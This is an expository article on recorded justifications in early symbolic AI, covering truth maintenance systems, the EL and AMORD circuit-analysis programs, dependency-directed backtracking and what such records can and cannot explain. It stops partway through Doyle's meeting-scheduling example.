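# Recorded justifications in early symbolic AI, and what they could explain

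## What a recorded justification is, and what questions it might answer

A justification record is a stored link from a fact in a program's database to the grounds for holding it, which are either the rule and earlier facts that produced it or the person who asserted it. In the 1970s and 1980s, several researchers built programs that kept such records. They worked in what people now call symbolic AI, where a program's knowledge consists of statements and rules that a person can read, and the program applies the rules to reach new conclusions. The researchers used the records to revise conclusions and steer search, and they hoped the records would also let a program explain itself.

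### Facts, rules and derivations

A fact, in these programs, is a statement in the database. It may be false in the world; the word means only that someone entered the statement or that the program worked it out. A premise is a fact that the program accepts without support from other facts. A rule licenses a new fact once certain other facts are present, and a derivation is the chain of rule applications that leads from the premises to a conclusion. Three lines are enough for an example:

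1. Turing is human.
2. Every human is fallible.
3. Turing is fallible.

A program can derive the third line in two ways. In forward chaining, it starts from the facts it has. When "Turing is human" enters the database, it triggers the rule, and the program adds "Turing is fallible" even if no query calls for it. In backward chaining, the program starts from a goal, such as showing that Turing is fallible. It looks for a rule with that conclusion, takes the rule's condition as a new goal, and finds "Turing is human" already in the database.

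Doyle (1976), in *The Use of Dependency Relationships in the Control of Reasoning*, a master's thesis proposal at MIT, called these antecedent and consequent reasoning. He argued that forward chaining could reach everything that backward chaining reaches, and that backward chaining is just one way of limiting forward chaining. Some limit is necessary because in most domains the great majority of possible deductions are irrelevant to the problem. This is usually called control, which means the choice of which step to take next, as distinct from whether that step is valid.

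### What a record adds to a conclusion

The worked example in Doyle's proposal uses the rule about fallibility with three facts about Socrates and Turing. Suppose that a program starts from these and has to find a fallible Greek. Its database might end up like this:

1. Socrates is Greek.
2. Socrates is human.
3. Turing is human.
4. Every human is fallible.
5. Turing is fallible.
6. Socrates is fallible.
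7. Socrates is a fallible Greek.

Nothing in the list ties one line to another. If line 3 turns out to be a typing error, a human reader sees at once that line 5 has lost its support, because a human reader understands the sentences. The program has seven entries and no such understanding. Its only safe course is to throw away lines 5 to 7 and derive everything again. Here is the same proof with two more columns:

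| Line | Statement | Reason | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Socrates is Greek | premise | 1 |
| 2 | Socrates is human | premise | 2 |
| 3 | Turing is human | premise | 3 |
| 4 | Every human is fallible | premise | 4 |
| 5 | Turing is fallible | rule 4 applied to 3 | 3, 4 |
| 6 | Socrates is fallible | rule 4 applied to 2 | 2, 4 |
| 7 | Socrates is a fallible Greek | 1 and 6 together | 1, 2, 4 |

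The reason column gives the immediate step behind each line. The last column lists the premises reached by tracing those steps all the way back, and a program can either store it or compute it from the reason column when needed. Now removing line 3 also removes line 5 but leaves lines 6 and 7 in place.

*Building Problem Solvers* (Forbus and de Kleer, 1993), a textbook with working programs, gives the record a standard form with three parts: a consequent (the fact derived), antecedents (the facts used) and an informant (a label such as the name of the inference rule). For line 6, the consequent is "Socrates is fallible", the antecedents are lines 2 and 4, and the informant might be "modus ponens", the logician's name for this kind of step. The system stores the informant and returns it on request, but the informant has no effect on which facts stand.

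Their design uses two programs. The problem solver draws the inferences, and a truth maintenance system stores the records and works out which facts currently hold. The truth maintenance system does not read the statements. It receives only the dependencies between them, for example, that entry 6 follows from entries 2 and 4. *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance* (Doyle, 1978) described how many problem-solving programs of the time scattered pieces of deduction through their text and execution, mixed with the computation that decided which deductions to make. A truth maintenance system was meant to solve this problem by gathering those pieces in one place.

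### Why researchers wanted the records

One motive for recording justifications was that programs sometimes had to retract something they had accepted. Data can be wrong, and Forbus and de Kleer imagine a medical program that receives a patient's temperature as 986 degrees. A program also often has to proceed on an assumption, which it holds provisionally because it has no grounds yet for choosing between alternatives. Sussman (1977), in *Electrical Design*, saw engineering design as the repair of plans that are almost right. An engineer who works that way routinely creates and removes faults, and to find a fault, the engineer needs a record of the exact set of assumptions behind each result.

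Search gave a more pressing reason to record justifications. In an illustration from Forbus and de Kleer, a design program must choose a strategy (A or B), a material (C or D) and a method of sizing the parts (E or F). A cannot go with C, and B cannot go with E, which leaves four consistent designs out of eight. The common technique was chronological backtracking, in which the program responds to a contradiction by undoing its most recent choice. After A, C, E fails, it tries A, C, F, which must also fail because A and C conflict. Later it tries B, D, E even though B, C, E has already failed and B and E conflict. If D and F together require a long stress calculation, the program runs it under A, discards the result on leaving A, and runs it again under B.

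With justification records, the program can trace the first contradiction to A and C, go straight back to the choice of material, and store the pair so that it never tries it again. This is called dependency-directed backtracking, and Forbus and de Kleer write that futile backtracking was historically the catalyst for truth maintenance systems. They agree that a programmer should put the tests in a better order wherever possible, here by testing A against C before choosing E, but say that often nobody understands the problem well enough to do this beforehand. The system keeps all its records, including those behind conclusions it has since dropped, and when rules take little computation to run again, the bookkeeping can take more computation than it saves.

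Recorded justifications could also help a program explain itself to its users. Sussman and Stallman (1975), in *Heuristic Techniques in Computer Aided Circuit Analysis*, wrote that their program EL could explain any result in terms of its own reasoning. The case for explanation seemed even stronger in medicine. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, pointed out that physicians argue with human consultants, asking whether some factor was considered or how much a finding mattered. He expected physicians to reject a program that only took in data and returned an answer. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, describe the explaining programs of the 1970s and 1980s as attempts to put a system's internal goals and strategies into words.

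The truth maintenance work itself put less emphasis on explanation. Doyle's (1977) one-page summary, *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving*, is mostly about belief revision, hypothetical reasoning and backtracking. It mentions explanation in a single sentence, which says that one can easily extract "the basic material of explanations" from the records. This is a modest claim, and probably the right one for records meant primarily for use by another part of the same program.

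### Record, trace and rationale

Suppose the program looking for a fallible Greek tried Turing first. It derived that Turing is fallible, checked whether he was Greek, found nothing, and then tried Socrates. A trace, which logs a program's steps in the order it took them, includes the steps about Turing. The justification record for line 7 lists lines 1 and 6 and nothing about Turing. If the program had started with Socrates, the trace would have been different, but the record for line 7 would have been the same. Doyle's thesis proposal made it a principle that the reasons for a fact consist only of the facts used to derive it and don't include the program's chronological history.

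Traces also record a program's bookkeeping. The Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an MIT program that recommended doses of the heart drug digitalis, could print what it had done for a particular patient. For a patient with myxedema, a thyroid disorder, the printout included a step that added myxedema to a list of reasons for reduction. Swartout thought such lines were more likely to confuse a physician than to help, because they described record keeping rather than medicine.

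A rationale, by contrast, is the reason a rule or method is sound. The same program applied a reduction factor of 0.75 when the calcium in a patient's blood was too high. The rationale is that high calcium, like digitalis, makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker. The programmers had to know this to write the rule, but they left it out because the program ran correctly without it. Even a complete log of the program's steps could not have included it.

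The literature uses the word "justification" for two of these things. In Doyle's papers, and in the textbook by Forbus and de Kleer, a justification is the stored link from a fact to its grounds. A later paper by Doyle calls the same links "reasons or justifications". Swartout uses "justify" to mean giving the rationale for a program's action. The word can be ambiguous in surveys. Chari, Gruen and colleagues (2020), in *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems*, report a scheme in which a "why" explanation contains the justification for a conclusion and a "how" explanation contains a trace. This leaves unclear whether the justification is a list of supporting facts or a defence of the rule. Calling the stored link a justification record, and the defence of the rule a rationale, distinguishes the two.

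### Six questions

A person who types "why?" into a reasoning program may want any of several kinds of explanation, and the program may be able to give some kinds but not others.

Justification records are best suited to showing what a conclusion rests on, since the program need only follow them back to the premises. In Forbus and de Kleer's example, Socrates died because he was mortal and drank poison. He was mortal because he was a man, and he drank the poison because he held dissident beliefs under a conservative government, and such governments required it. A fact may have several derivations, but the simplest truth maintenance system in their book has to find only one, and which one it finds may depend on the order in which the records arrived. The user therefore gets sufficient grounds for the conclusion, but perhaps not the ones a specialist would have mentioned first.

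*What would change if someone withdrew one input?* To answer this, the program follows the records forwards, and it needs all the derivations on file. If a user had also asserted directly that Socrates is fallible, line 6 would have two records and would remain if line 2 were withdrawn. Doyle noted in 1976 that some systems stored only one derivation at a time. Replacing an input is harder than withdrawing it. The records show which conclusions are lost when the temperature of 986 degrees is withdrawn, but the program has to run its rules again to find what follows from 98.6.

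*Why did it not conclude something else?* Suppose the user expected the program to conclude that Plato is fallible. The program never did, so there is no derivation to follow. A rule did not fire because the fact that Plato is human was missing, and to discover this the program must search its rules for one that could have produced the conclusion. Doyle proposed a partial solution for facts that have possible derivations on record, none of which currently holds. The whole set of derivations counts as the explanation of the fact's absence, and a reader can use it to see what is missing. If no rule has ever produced a derivation for the fact, the set is empty and the reader can't learn this from it.

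The question *Why did it take this step now?* is about control. MYCIN, a Stanford program that diagnosed infections and recommended drugs, chained backwards from its goals and asked the user for facts as it needed them. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) gives an example in which MYCIN asks whether a patient lives in a crowded environment. The user types WHY, and MYCIN prints the rule that needs the answer. The rule requires that the infection be meningitis and, two clauses later, that it be bacterial. MYCIN could not explain why it checked for meningitis first. The order reflects a strategy of working from general diseases to specific ones, but the strategy was encoded only in the order of the clauses. A justification record would not have preserved it either, since both conditions would appear there simply as antecedents. People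 have a practical reason to ask about such steps, because an irrelevant question from a program is usually a symptom of a deeper problem, according to the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*.

*Why is the rule it used a good one?* In the spring of 1979 Swartout had medical students and fellows run the digitalis program and ask questions aloud, which he tried to answer. After reading the recommendations, one user asked why they should temporarily reduce the dose. Swartout replied that the patient was facing surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The program's own explanation routines could not have answered the question. Chari and colleagues call expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from specialists' knowledge, "inherently explainable" because they reach their conclusions by rules. That seems fair when the user wants to know which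 rules and facts the program used, but it is too generous when the user doubts the rule.

*Did the stated reasons in fact produce the output?* An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the output. Canned text, which a programmer writes in advance and attaches to parts of the code, is the clearest example of an explanation that can become unfaithful. Swartout observed that a programmer can change the code without changing the text, so that the printed explanation no longer matches what the program does. Explanations generated from the code itself avoid this problem. Justification records are nearly as safe when the rule application that adds a conclusion also writes its record. But the truth maintenance system in Forbus and de Kleer's design cannot check the records it receives. If a piece of code uses a fact without listing it among the antecedents, the record is incomplete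 but looks the same as a complete one. The record also omits the computation that, in Doyle's description, decides which deductions to make, so even an accurate record only partly explains why the program reached one conclusion and not another.

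## EL and AMORD: reasons attached to every deduction about a circuit

EL analysed direct-current bias circuits, the sources, resistors and transistors that set the steady voltages and currents in a device such as an amplifier before any signal arrives. The classical method is to write equations for the whole circuit and solve them together. This gives correct numbers, but each answer may depend on every equation, so no voltage has a short derivation that a person can follow. Sussman and Stallman instead built EL around "inspection" methods, the shortcuts an engineer uses to work out values from a diagram one part at a time.

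### Values passed from part to part

*Forward Reasoning and Dependency-Directed Backtracking in a System for Computer-Aided Circuit Analysis* (Stallman and Sussman, 1976) describes a version of EL written as a set of rules about electricity in a rule language called ARS. ARS runs a rule when facts matching the rule's pattern appear in the database. Stallman and Sussman thought this forward chaining resembled the way expert circuit analysts work. They called the method propagation of constraints, where a constraint is a relation, such as Ohm's law, between quantities at one place in the circuit.

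Suppose a single loop contains a voltage source and two resistors, R1 of 4 kilohms and R2 of 1 kilohm. A user enters the voltage across R1, which is 8 V, and wants to know the voltage of the source. Ohm's law makes voltage equal to current times resistance, so the current through R1 is 2 milliamps (mA). The same current flows through R2, which therefore has 2 V across it, and the source must supply the sum of the two voltages. With the records attached, the database looks like this:

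| Line | Fact | Rule | Antecedents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The voltage across R1 is 8 V | premise | none |
| 2 | R1 is 4 kilohms | premise | none |
| 3 | R2 is 1 kilohm | premise | none |
| 4 | The source, R1 and R2 form one loop | premise | none |
| 5 | The current through R1 is 2 mA | Ohm's law | 1, 2 |
| 6 | The current through R2 is 2 mA | same current around a loop | 4, 5 |
| 7 | The voltage across R2 is 2 V | Ohm's law | 3, 6 |
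| 8 | The source supplies 10 V | voltages around a loop balance | 1, 4, 7 |

A user who asks why the source supplies 10 V gets the record on line 8, which in English means that R1 and R2 share a loop with the source and have 8 V and 2 V across them. If the user then asks why R2 has 2 V across it, line 7 lists Ohm's law, the resistance of R2 and the current through it. Two more questions lead back to the premises.

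Ohm's law appears twice in the table, once to get a current from a voltage and once to get a voltage from a current. EL uses it in whichever direction the known values allow and records the deduction in that direction, so some of the answers are odd as physical explanations. The source drives the current that produces the voltages across the resistors, but in the record the source voltage is deduced from those voltages. An engineer who asked "why 10 V?" about a real circuit might expect to hear that somebody installed a 10 V battery. The record instead gives the grounds for believing the figure, which a person checking the analysis needs, but it is not a reliable guide to cause.

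### Facts that support each other

ARS keeps every derivation it finds for a fact. According to Doyle, its builders adopted this approach after finding that backtracking could create circular support when only one derivation was stored.

Such a circle can arise in the circuit above. Once line 8 is in the database, the loop rule can use it to deduce that R2 has 2 V across it, since the source supplies 10 V and R1 takes 8 V. Line 7 now has a second derivation, which rests on line 8. Suppose the user then withdraws the resistance of R2. The first derivation of line 7 fails. If the program switches to the second, lines 7 and 8 rest on each other, and both stay in the database although neither has any independent support. With R2 unknown and 8 V across R1, the source could supply any voltage above 8 V.

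To prevent this, ARS used what its builders called fact garbage collection, by analogy with how programming languages reclaim unused memory. Whenever a fact lost its support, ARS checked whether each fact in the database had a non-circular derivation from premises. Facts that did were "in", and the rest were "out", meaning only that the program currently had no valid reason for them. In the example, lines 7 and 8 go out, while lines 5 and 6 stay in. If the user measures R2 again and restores line 3, lines 7 and 8 come back in from their stored records, without EL repeating the arithmetic. Doyle objected that ARS wasted computation by checking every fact each time any fact went out, including facts with no connection to the change.

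### Guessing the state of a transistor

A resistor obeys the same law whatever the circuit does, but a transistor is harder to analyse because its behaviour changes with the voltages around it. A small current into one terminal, the base, controls a larger current between the other two, from the collector to the emitter. For hand calculation, engineers usually treat a transistor as being in one of three states. When it is cut off, it passes no current. When it is active, the collector current is a fixed multiple of the base current. When it is saturated, it acts much like a closed switch, with the collector about 0.2 V above the emitter.

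The equations for each state are easy to solve, but an engineer needs to know the state to choose the equations and needs to solve them to learn the state. EL assumes a state, propagates the resulting values, and checks whether they are possible in that state.

Suppose a transistor has its emitter at 0 V, a base current of 0.05 mA and a gain of 100, and its collector connects to a 10 V supply through a 4 kilohm resistor. If the program guesses that the transistor is active, the collector current is 5 mA. That current would put 20 V across the resistor and leave the collector at minus 10 V, which is impossible for an active transistor with its emitter at 0 V. The program's records trace the contradiction to the supply, the resistor, the gain, the base current and the guess. Only the guess is open to choice, so the program retracts it and every value that depended on it. If it next tries the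 saturated state, the resistor has 9.8 V across it and carries 2.45 mA. These values are consistent, since the base current could support up to 5 mA.

With several transistors, this can save a lot of search. Five transistors with three states each have 243 combinations. Suppose that the first cannot be active while the third is cut off, and that the conflict appears only after the program has chosen all five states. Chronological backtracking would try all nine combinations of the fourth and fifth transistors before changing the third, and would repeat this for each state of the second, failing 27 times for the same reason. EL traces the first failure to the two guesses responsible and records that they cannot hold together, which rules out the other 26 combinations at once. Later researchers called such a record a nogood.

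Stallman and Sussman claimed that this gave effective control of combinatorial search. How much searching it avoids depends on the circuit. A conflict between two guesses eliminates 27 of the 243 combinations, but a conflict that involves all five guesses eliminates only one, so the program has done the work of keeping records and gained almost nothing over trying the combinations in turn. The method suits circuits because a transistor's state often depends mainly on nearby parts, which keeps many conflicts small.

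### Debugging a design

The same records help a designer whose circuit does not behave as intended. Suppose the transistor above was meant to be an amplifier stage, with its collector near 5 V so that the output could swing in both directions, but the analysis puts the collector at 0.2 V. Sussman wanted an automated designer to recover from failures like this and learn as much as possible from them.

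His requirement that each result come with the exact set of assumptions behind it is easiest to understand if we treat that set as a list of parts the designer might need to change. If the list leaves out the 4 kilohm resistor, the designer may never look at the part that needs changing. If it includes every component on the board, it doesn't help. The records for the 0.2 V reading list this transistor and the values around it, and omit any later stage that had no part in the calculation. De Kleer later applied the same reasoning to finding broken components in circuits whose design was sound.

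Repairing the stage means using the constraints in a third direction, to calculate a part value from the behaviour the designer wants. If the supply is 10 V and the designer wants 5 V at the collector and 5 mA through the resistor, the resistor must be 1 kilohm. In *Propagation of Constraints Applied to Circuit Synthesis*, de Kleer and Sussman described SYN, a design aid that extended propagation to this task. They objected to numerical optimisation, the usual alternative for larger problems, because it made it hard to see what an answer was based on or how it related to the design requirements. With propagation, the program can record how the 1 kilohm value follows from the required 5 V.

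### AMORD: goals as facts with reasons

EL recorded why a value held, but not why it worked on that value when it did or why it tried one transistor state before another. In *Explicit Control of Reasoning*, de Kleer, Doyle and colleagues proposed writing down knowledge about control, which is usually implicit in a problem solver, so that the program could reason about it too. They built the language AMORD for this.

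*AMORD* (de Kleer, Doyle and colleagues, 1977), a manual with worked examples and an annotated interpreter, begins with a rule that joins facts with "and". The rule is valid but useless when written for forward chaining. Given a fact A, it adds "A and A", then "A and (A and A)", and never stops. The remedy is to run the rule only when a conjunction is a goal. AMORD stores each goal in the database as an entry beginning with the word SHOW, so a goal is a fact with a name and a reason like any other.

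The search for a fallible Greek makes the arrangement clearer. With AMORD's rules for conjunctions and for implications, and with Greek as the first condition, the database would include these entries:

| Entry | Statement | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | SHOW: someone is Greek and fallible | the user's request |
| G2 | SHOW: someone is Greek | G1 |
| F1 | Socrates is Greek | premise |
| G3 | SHOW: Socrates is fallible | G1, F1 |
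| F2 | Every human is fallible | premise |
| G4 | SHOW: Socrates is human | G3, F2 |
| F3 | Socrates is human | premise |
| F4 | Socrates is fallible | F2, F3 |
| F5 | Socrates is Greek and fallible | F1, F4 |

A user can now ask why the program is trying to show that Socrates is human. The record for G4 gives the goal that G4 serves and the general statement that makes it relevant. The record for G3 adds that the program considered Socrates because it had already found that he was Greek.

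The goals rest partly on ordinary facts, as G3 rests on F1, but F4 and F5 rest on no goals. De Kleer and colleagues insist on this separation so that decisions about what to work on cannot affect the truth of what the program derives. If the user cancels the request, G1 goes out, and the other goals go out with it. AMORD runs a rule on a fact only when both are in, so work on those goals stops. F5, which says that Socrates is a fallible Greek, stays in because it does not depend on the goals.

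AMORD has two commands for reading the records. WHY prints the one reason that currently supports a fact, and EXPLAIN prints the complete proof. A fact can have several recorded reasons, and Doyle's truth maintenance system chooses which one currently supports it.

### Reasons for a guess

AMORD also records a reason for each guess. The ASSUME command makes a fact hold as long as there is some reason to need the assumption and the fact's negation is out. In the manual's traffic signal example, a rule assumes that any signal is green, with the label "Optimism". If the program learns that the signal is not green, the rule assumes yellow, with the label "Hope-Yet". If the signal is not yellow either, the rule concludes that it is red, with the label "Rats", by ordinary deduction from the other two failures.

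A rule for transistors could take the same form, trying the active state first, then saturated, then cut off. If a user asked why the transistor in the amplifier stage is saturated, the program could answer that it is not active and that nothing counts against saturation. The user might then ask why it is not active. When AMORD's record-keeper backtracks, it creates new facts that summarise the failure, and these appear in explanations alongside the facts that the rules produced.

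Such a summary remains valid after the program has abandoned the guess that caused the failure, so it can prevent the same failure later. It still depends on the other facts involved, including the 4 kilohm resistor. When the designer replaces that resistor with a 1 kilohm one, the argument against the active state no longer holds, and the program can assume that state again. A program that had stored only "this transistor is not active" would have kept that conclusion for the repaired circuit.

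No record explains why the rule tries active before saturated, however. The preference is in the order in which the programmer nested the rules.

### What the interpreter leaves unrecorded

The same gap exists for goals. In the search for a fallible Greek, G3 cites F1, which shows that the second condition waited for an answer to the first. The manual also gives a version of the rule that sets both goals at once. That version also reaches only correct conclusions, but it would have the program try to prove that Turing is fallible before finding that he is irrelevant to the search. The manual explains that the first version is better because an answer to one condition narrows the search for the other. A user who asked why the program looked for Greeks first would want this rationale, but it exists only in the manual's prose. MYCIN's builders left a medical strategy implicit in the order of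 a rule's clauses, and AMORD's nested rules can leave a strategy implicit in much the same way.

AMORD pairs each rule with each fact that might match it and puts the pairs in a queue. When a pair reaches the front, the interpreter checks that the rule and the fact are both in and that they actually match, then runs the rule. If either is out, the interpreter sets the pair aside until both are in. If they do not match, it discards the pair. When the queue is empty, the interpreter runs any programs the user has posted, then any functions the user has reserved for the end, and then waits for new input.

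Facts and rules have entries in the truth maintenance system, but pairs in the queue do not. If two goals are both in, their positions in the queue determine which one the program works on first, and AMORD records no reason for those positions. The manual does not specify the order in which rules run, and describes this interpreter only as roughly depth-first, following up new results before it returns to older ones. By default, AMORD prints each newly accepted fact with its reason, which gives the user a running trace, but the trace omits failed matches and postponed pairs. A programmer might use one of the functions reserved for the end to make a guess when there is nothing left to deduce, and the reason for guessing at that moment would be that the queue was empty.

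For many purposes, the order in which AMORD runs its rules hardly matters. If a run involves no assumptions and eventually stops, AMORD has run every rule on every matching fact, and the order has not affected its final conclusions. The order does affect how long the run takes, and a user who asks "why this step now?" may well be complaining about that. AMORD's recorded justifications can show why something is a goal, but they can show why the program pursued that goal before another only when a programmer has written the preference into a fact.

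The reasons for ordinary facts also have weak points. The programmer, not AMORD, works out which facts a conclusion depends on and lists them inside the rule. The manual warns that this requires careful thought. The first item on the list is normally just a label, and no fact's reason ever cites a rule. If a programmer writes Ohm's law as an AMORD rule, gets the formula wrong and then withdraws the rule, the currents it produced stay in. General statements entered as facts, such as "every human is fallible", are safer because conclusions drawn from them cite them.

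Some steps also run outside AMORD. To establish that two constants are different, one of the manual's rules calls SCHEME, the underlying programming language, then records the result with the label "Equality" and no antecedents. A user who asks why the constants differ sees only that label. Ordinary code would also do the arithmetic for a circuit, so a record could include Ohm's law and the two values used but could not show that the division was right.

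### Propagators and machines that account for themselves

Sussman returned to propagation with Alexey Radul, and in 2009 they described networks of small independent machines, called propagators, that communicate through shared cells. EL's facts gave a voltage a definite value, but a cell holds the information collected so far about a quantity, and several sources can add to it. If one measurement puts the source between 9.5 and 10.5 V and another puts it between 9.8 and 11 V, the cell holds the overlap, 9.8 to 10.5 V. The network can also store the premises behind that range, which here include both measurements because each supplies one end.

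In doctoral work with Sussman at MIT, Leilani Gilpin designed a system for self-driving cars in which each part of the software gives reasons for its outputs. When the outputs conflict, another component compares the reasons. Some of the parts are neural networks, which don't produce justification records like EL's. A monitor outside the network therefore checks its output against common-sense knowledge and explains why the output is or isn't reasonable. This can catch an absurd report, such as a mailbox crossing the road, but it doesn't explain how the network arrived at the report.

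## Doyle's truth maintenance system: belief as the possession of a valid reason

AMORD used a separate program to keep track of reasons, a truth maintenance system that Doyle had been designing since 1976. He described it in his master's thesis at MIT and, more fully, in a 1979 journal paper, *A Truth Maintenance System*. *Truth Maintenance* (McAllester 1990) describes it as an independent module that maintained beliefs for general problem-solving systems. A program about circuits and a program about meetings could use the same module, as long as each reported its inferences in the form the module required. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* counts Doyle's system among the important developments behind belief revision, the study of how a body of beliefs should change in response to new information.

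### Reasons before beliefs

Doyle's 1979 paper begins by claiming that an attitude, whether a belief, desire, intention or action, is rational when there is an acceptable reason for holding it, and that rational thought is the process of finding such reasons. In his account, a program has a stock of reasons, and its beliefs are whatever those reasons support at the moment. To change a belief, the program has to add or remove a reason. The usual view treated the beliefs themselves as the stock, a set of statements that inference adds to.

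Doyle's system believes a statement when it has a valid reason for it, whether or not the statement is true. "Truth maintenance" was therefore a poor name, and Doyle replaced it with "reason maintenance" in a 1980 report. *The Ins and Outs of Reason Maintenance* (Doyle, 1983) calls the new name "less deceptive" and also corrects the common impression that the system keeps a program's beliefs consistent. The system will hold both a statement and its negation if both have valid reasons and nobody has specified that they conflict. The older name survived, and Forbus and de Kleer were still using it in 1993.

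Starting from reasons makes it easier to handle conclusions that a program should drop when it learns more. Given that Tweety is a bird, a program may conclude that Tweety flies, but not if it also has the information that Tweety is a penguin. Ordinary logic does not allow this, because adding premises never invalidates a proof. Logicians call that property monotonicity, and reasoning that lacks it nonmonotonic. Doyle (1994), in *Reasoned Assumptions and Rational Psychology*, distinguishes nonmonotonicity from ordinary changes in belief over time, such as changes in a program's beliefs about what is in front of its camera. In Tweety's case, nothing in the world has to change. The conclusion follows from one body of information but not from a larger one. Doyle's system handles this with a kind of reason that depends on what the program does not believe.

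### Nodes and justifications

The system represents each item it tracks as a node, which usually stands for a statement but can also stand for a rule, a goal or a procedure. Each node has a list of justifications, each of which is a possible reason for it. A node is "in" if at least one of its justifications is valid and "out" if none is.

A statement and its negation have separate nodes, so there are four possibilities for any statement:

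| "The meeting is at 10" | "The meeting is not at 10" | What the program has |
|---|---|---|
| in | out | a reason for 10 only |
| out | in | a reason against 10 only |
| out | out | no reason either way |
| in | in | reasons for both |

The system allows all four rows because it treats the nodes as unrelated until a justification connects them. A two-way division into true and false could not represent the last two.

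The main kind of justification is the support-list justification, which consists of two lists of nodes, the inlist and the outlist. It is valid exactly when every node in the inlist is in and every node in the outlist is out. Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, writes such a reason as (I, O, c), where I is the inlist, O is the outlist and c is the node that the reason supports. If N is the set of nodes that are in, the reason is valid when I ⊆ N and N ∩ O = ∅, and c must then belong to N as well. This one form covers premises, deductions and assumptions:

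| Kind of belief | Inlist | Outlist | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise | empty | empty | Turing is human |
| Ordinary deduction | the facts used | empty | Turing is fallible, from "Turing is human" and "every human is fallible" |
| Assumption | the reasons for assuming it, if any | whatever would count against it | Tweety flies, with "Tweety is a bird" in the inlist and "Tweety is a penguin" in the outlist |

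According to Doyle's 1978 memo, an assumption's outlist gives the specific gap in the program's knowledge that permits the assumption. If the problem solver later finds a reason to believe that Tweety is a penguin, that node comes in, the justification becomes invalid, and "Tweety flies" goes out unless it has some other support.

Checking an outlist takes very little work, because the system only looks at a label. It does not try to prove that Tweety is a penguin, even if a proof is available that the problem solver has not yet found. Doyle and Drew McDermott also formalized the idea as a logic in which a program may assume something if it cannot prove the contrary. By 1994 Doyle thought that this logic and others like it had brought many able people into the subject but had described the idea badly. One of his complaints was that the logic replaced a trivial check with a difficult or even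 impossible one. When a program built on his system explains that it assumed something because nothing counted against it, this means only that the program had no valid reason on record against it, whether or not it had searched for one.

Programmers sometimes misread "out" as "false". In an example from the 1978 memo, a programmer who wants to assume a statement F unless it is false might put F in its own outlist. The justification then makes F "in" exactly when F is "out", and no labelling can satisfy it. The programmer should have put the negation of F in the outlist. In Doyle's experience, confusing "in" and "out" with true and false was the most common cause of such loops.

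A justification can also be a conditional proof, which names a consequent and a set of hypotheses and is valid if the consequent would be in whenever the hypotheses held. A mathematician does something similar by supposing P, deriving Q, and concluding "if P then Q". The conclusion no longer depends on P, though it still depends on anything else the derivation used. To test exactly whether a conditional-proof justification is valid, a program would have to consider states of belief other than its current one. Doyle's 1983 definition refers to every admissible state in which the hypotheses hold and that is as close as possible to the current one. His program used an approximation. When the hypotheses and the consequent were all in, it traced the argument for the consequent, removed the hypotheses and everything that depended on them, and kept the rest as an ordinary support list.

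### What happens when a reason arrives

Suppose that the problem solver reports a new justification for a node. The system proceeds roughly as follows:

1. It adds the justification to the node's list and makes a note at every node that the justification mentions, so that later changes to those nodes will lead back to this one.
2. If the node is already in, it stops, since the node has merely gained a spare reason. If the node is out and the justification is invalid, it records a node responsible for the failure and stops.
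3. If the node is out and the justification is valid, the node has to come in. The system collects every other node whose current label rests on this one, directly or through other nodes.
4. It erases the labels of all the nodes it has collected.
5. It re-examines their justifications, oldest first, relying only on nodes that have labels. A node comes in if one of its justifications is valid and goes out if all of them fail. Each new label may settle others.
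6. If some nodes still wait on each other, it treats the unlabelled ones as out, and works out the consequences.
7. It checks whether any node that the problem solver has marked as a contradiction has come in, and reports the changed labels to the problem solver.

Removing a justification starts the same process if the node depended on it. In both cases the system checks only the part of the network that the change could affect, whereas EL's rule language checked the whole database.

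Erasing the labels in step 4 prevents circular support, which the builders of EL's rule language had also guarded against. In an example from the 1978 memo, a program can use the equation x + y = 4 to deduce y = 3 from x = 1, or x = 1 from y = 3. Suppose someone measures x and later withdraws the measurement. With both labels erased, neither deduction has a starting point, so both values go out.

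Doyle later summed up the requirements for a finished labelling in two principles. Stability requires a node to be in if and only if at least one of its reasons is valid. Groundedness requires every node that is in to have a non-circular argument made of valid reasons. Keeping x = 1 and y = 3 after the measurement is removed would satisfy stability but violate groundedness.

Two nodes can also each depend on the other being out. If F and G are each in the other's outlist, either may be in while the other is out, and both labellings satisfy the two principles. Doyle's system picks one of them and is designed to change as few labels as possible. Doyle knew of no fast way to guarantee the smallest change, so the program makes local choices that usually come close. It keeps a single set of beliefs at a time, while de Kleer's later assumption-based system keeps many at once.

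For each node that is in, the system picks one valid justification as the supporting one, because the full set of valid justifications can contain circles even when every belief has good support. While the measurement of x stands, the deduction of x from y is also valid, and a program that followed every valid justification backwards from y could loop forever. Following only the supporting justifications always leads back to premises and assumptions. It also saves work, because the system can ignore the failure of any other justification. If several justifications were valid when the system last re-examined the node, it chose the oldest, so which argument a user gets depends on the order in which the problem solver happened to work.

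### Two clashes over a meeting

The system does not recognise a contradiction by reading statements. The problem solver has to create a node, give it a justification and declare it a contradiction. If that node comes in, the system starts dependency-directed backtracking, the method of tracing a failure to its assumptions that Stallman and Sussman had developed for circuits. The 1979 paper illustrates it with a program that schedules a meeting, preferably at 10 a.m., in room 813 or room 801. At the start there are four nodes:

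| Node | Statement | Justification | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The meeting is at 10 | inlist empty, outlist 2 | in |
| 2 | The meeting is not at 10 | none | out |
| 3 | The meeting is in room 813 | inlist empty, outlist 4 | in |
| 4 | The meeting is in room 801 | none | out |

The program assumes 10 o'clock because it has no reason to reject that time, and it assumes room 813 because it has no reason to choose 801.

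An earlier booking turns out to rule out room 813 at 10. The problem solver creates node 5, with nodes 1 and 3 in its inlist, and declares it a contradiction. The backtracker traces the support of node 5 and finds two assumptions, the time and the room. It then creates node 6, a nogood stating that the meeting cannot be both at 10 and in room 813. The justification of node 6 is a conditional proof of the contradiction from the two assumptions. Node 5 depends only on those assumptions, so removing them leaves node 6 with no dependencies and the same standing as a premise.

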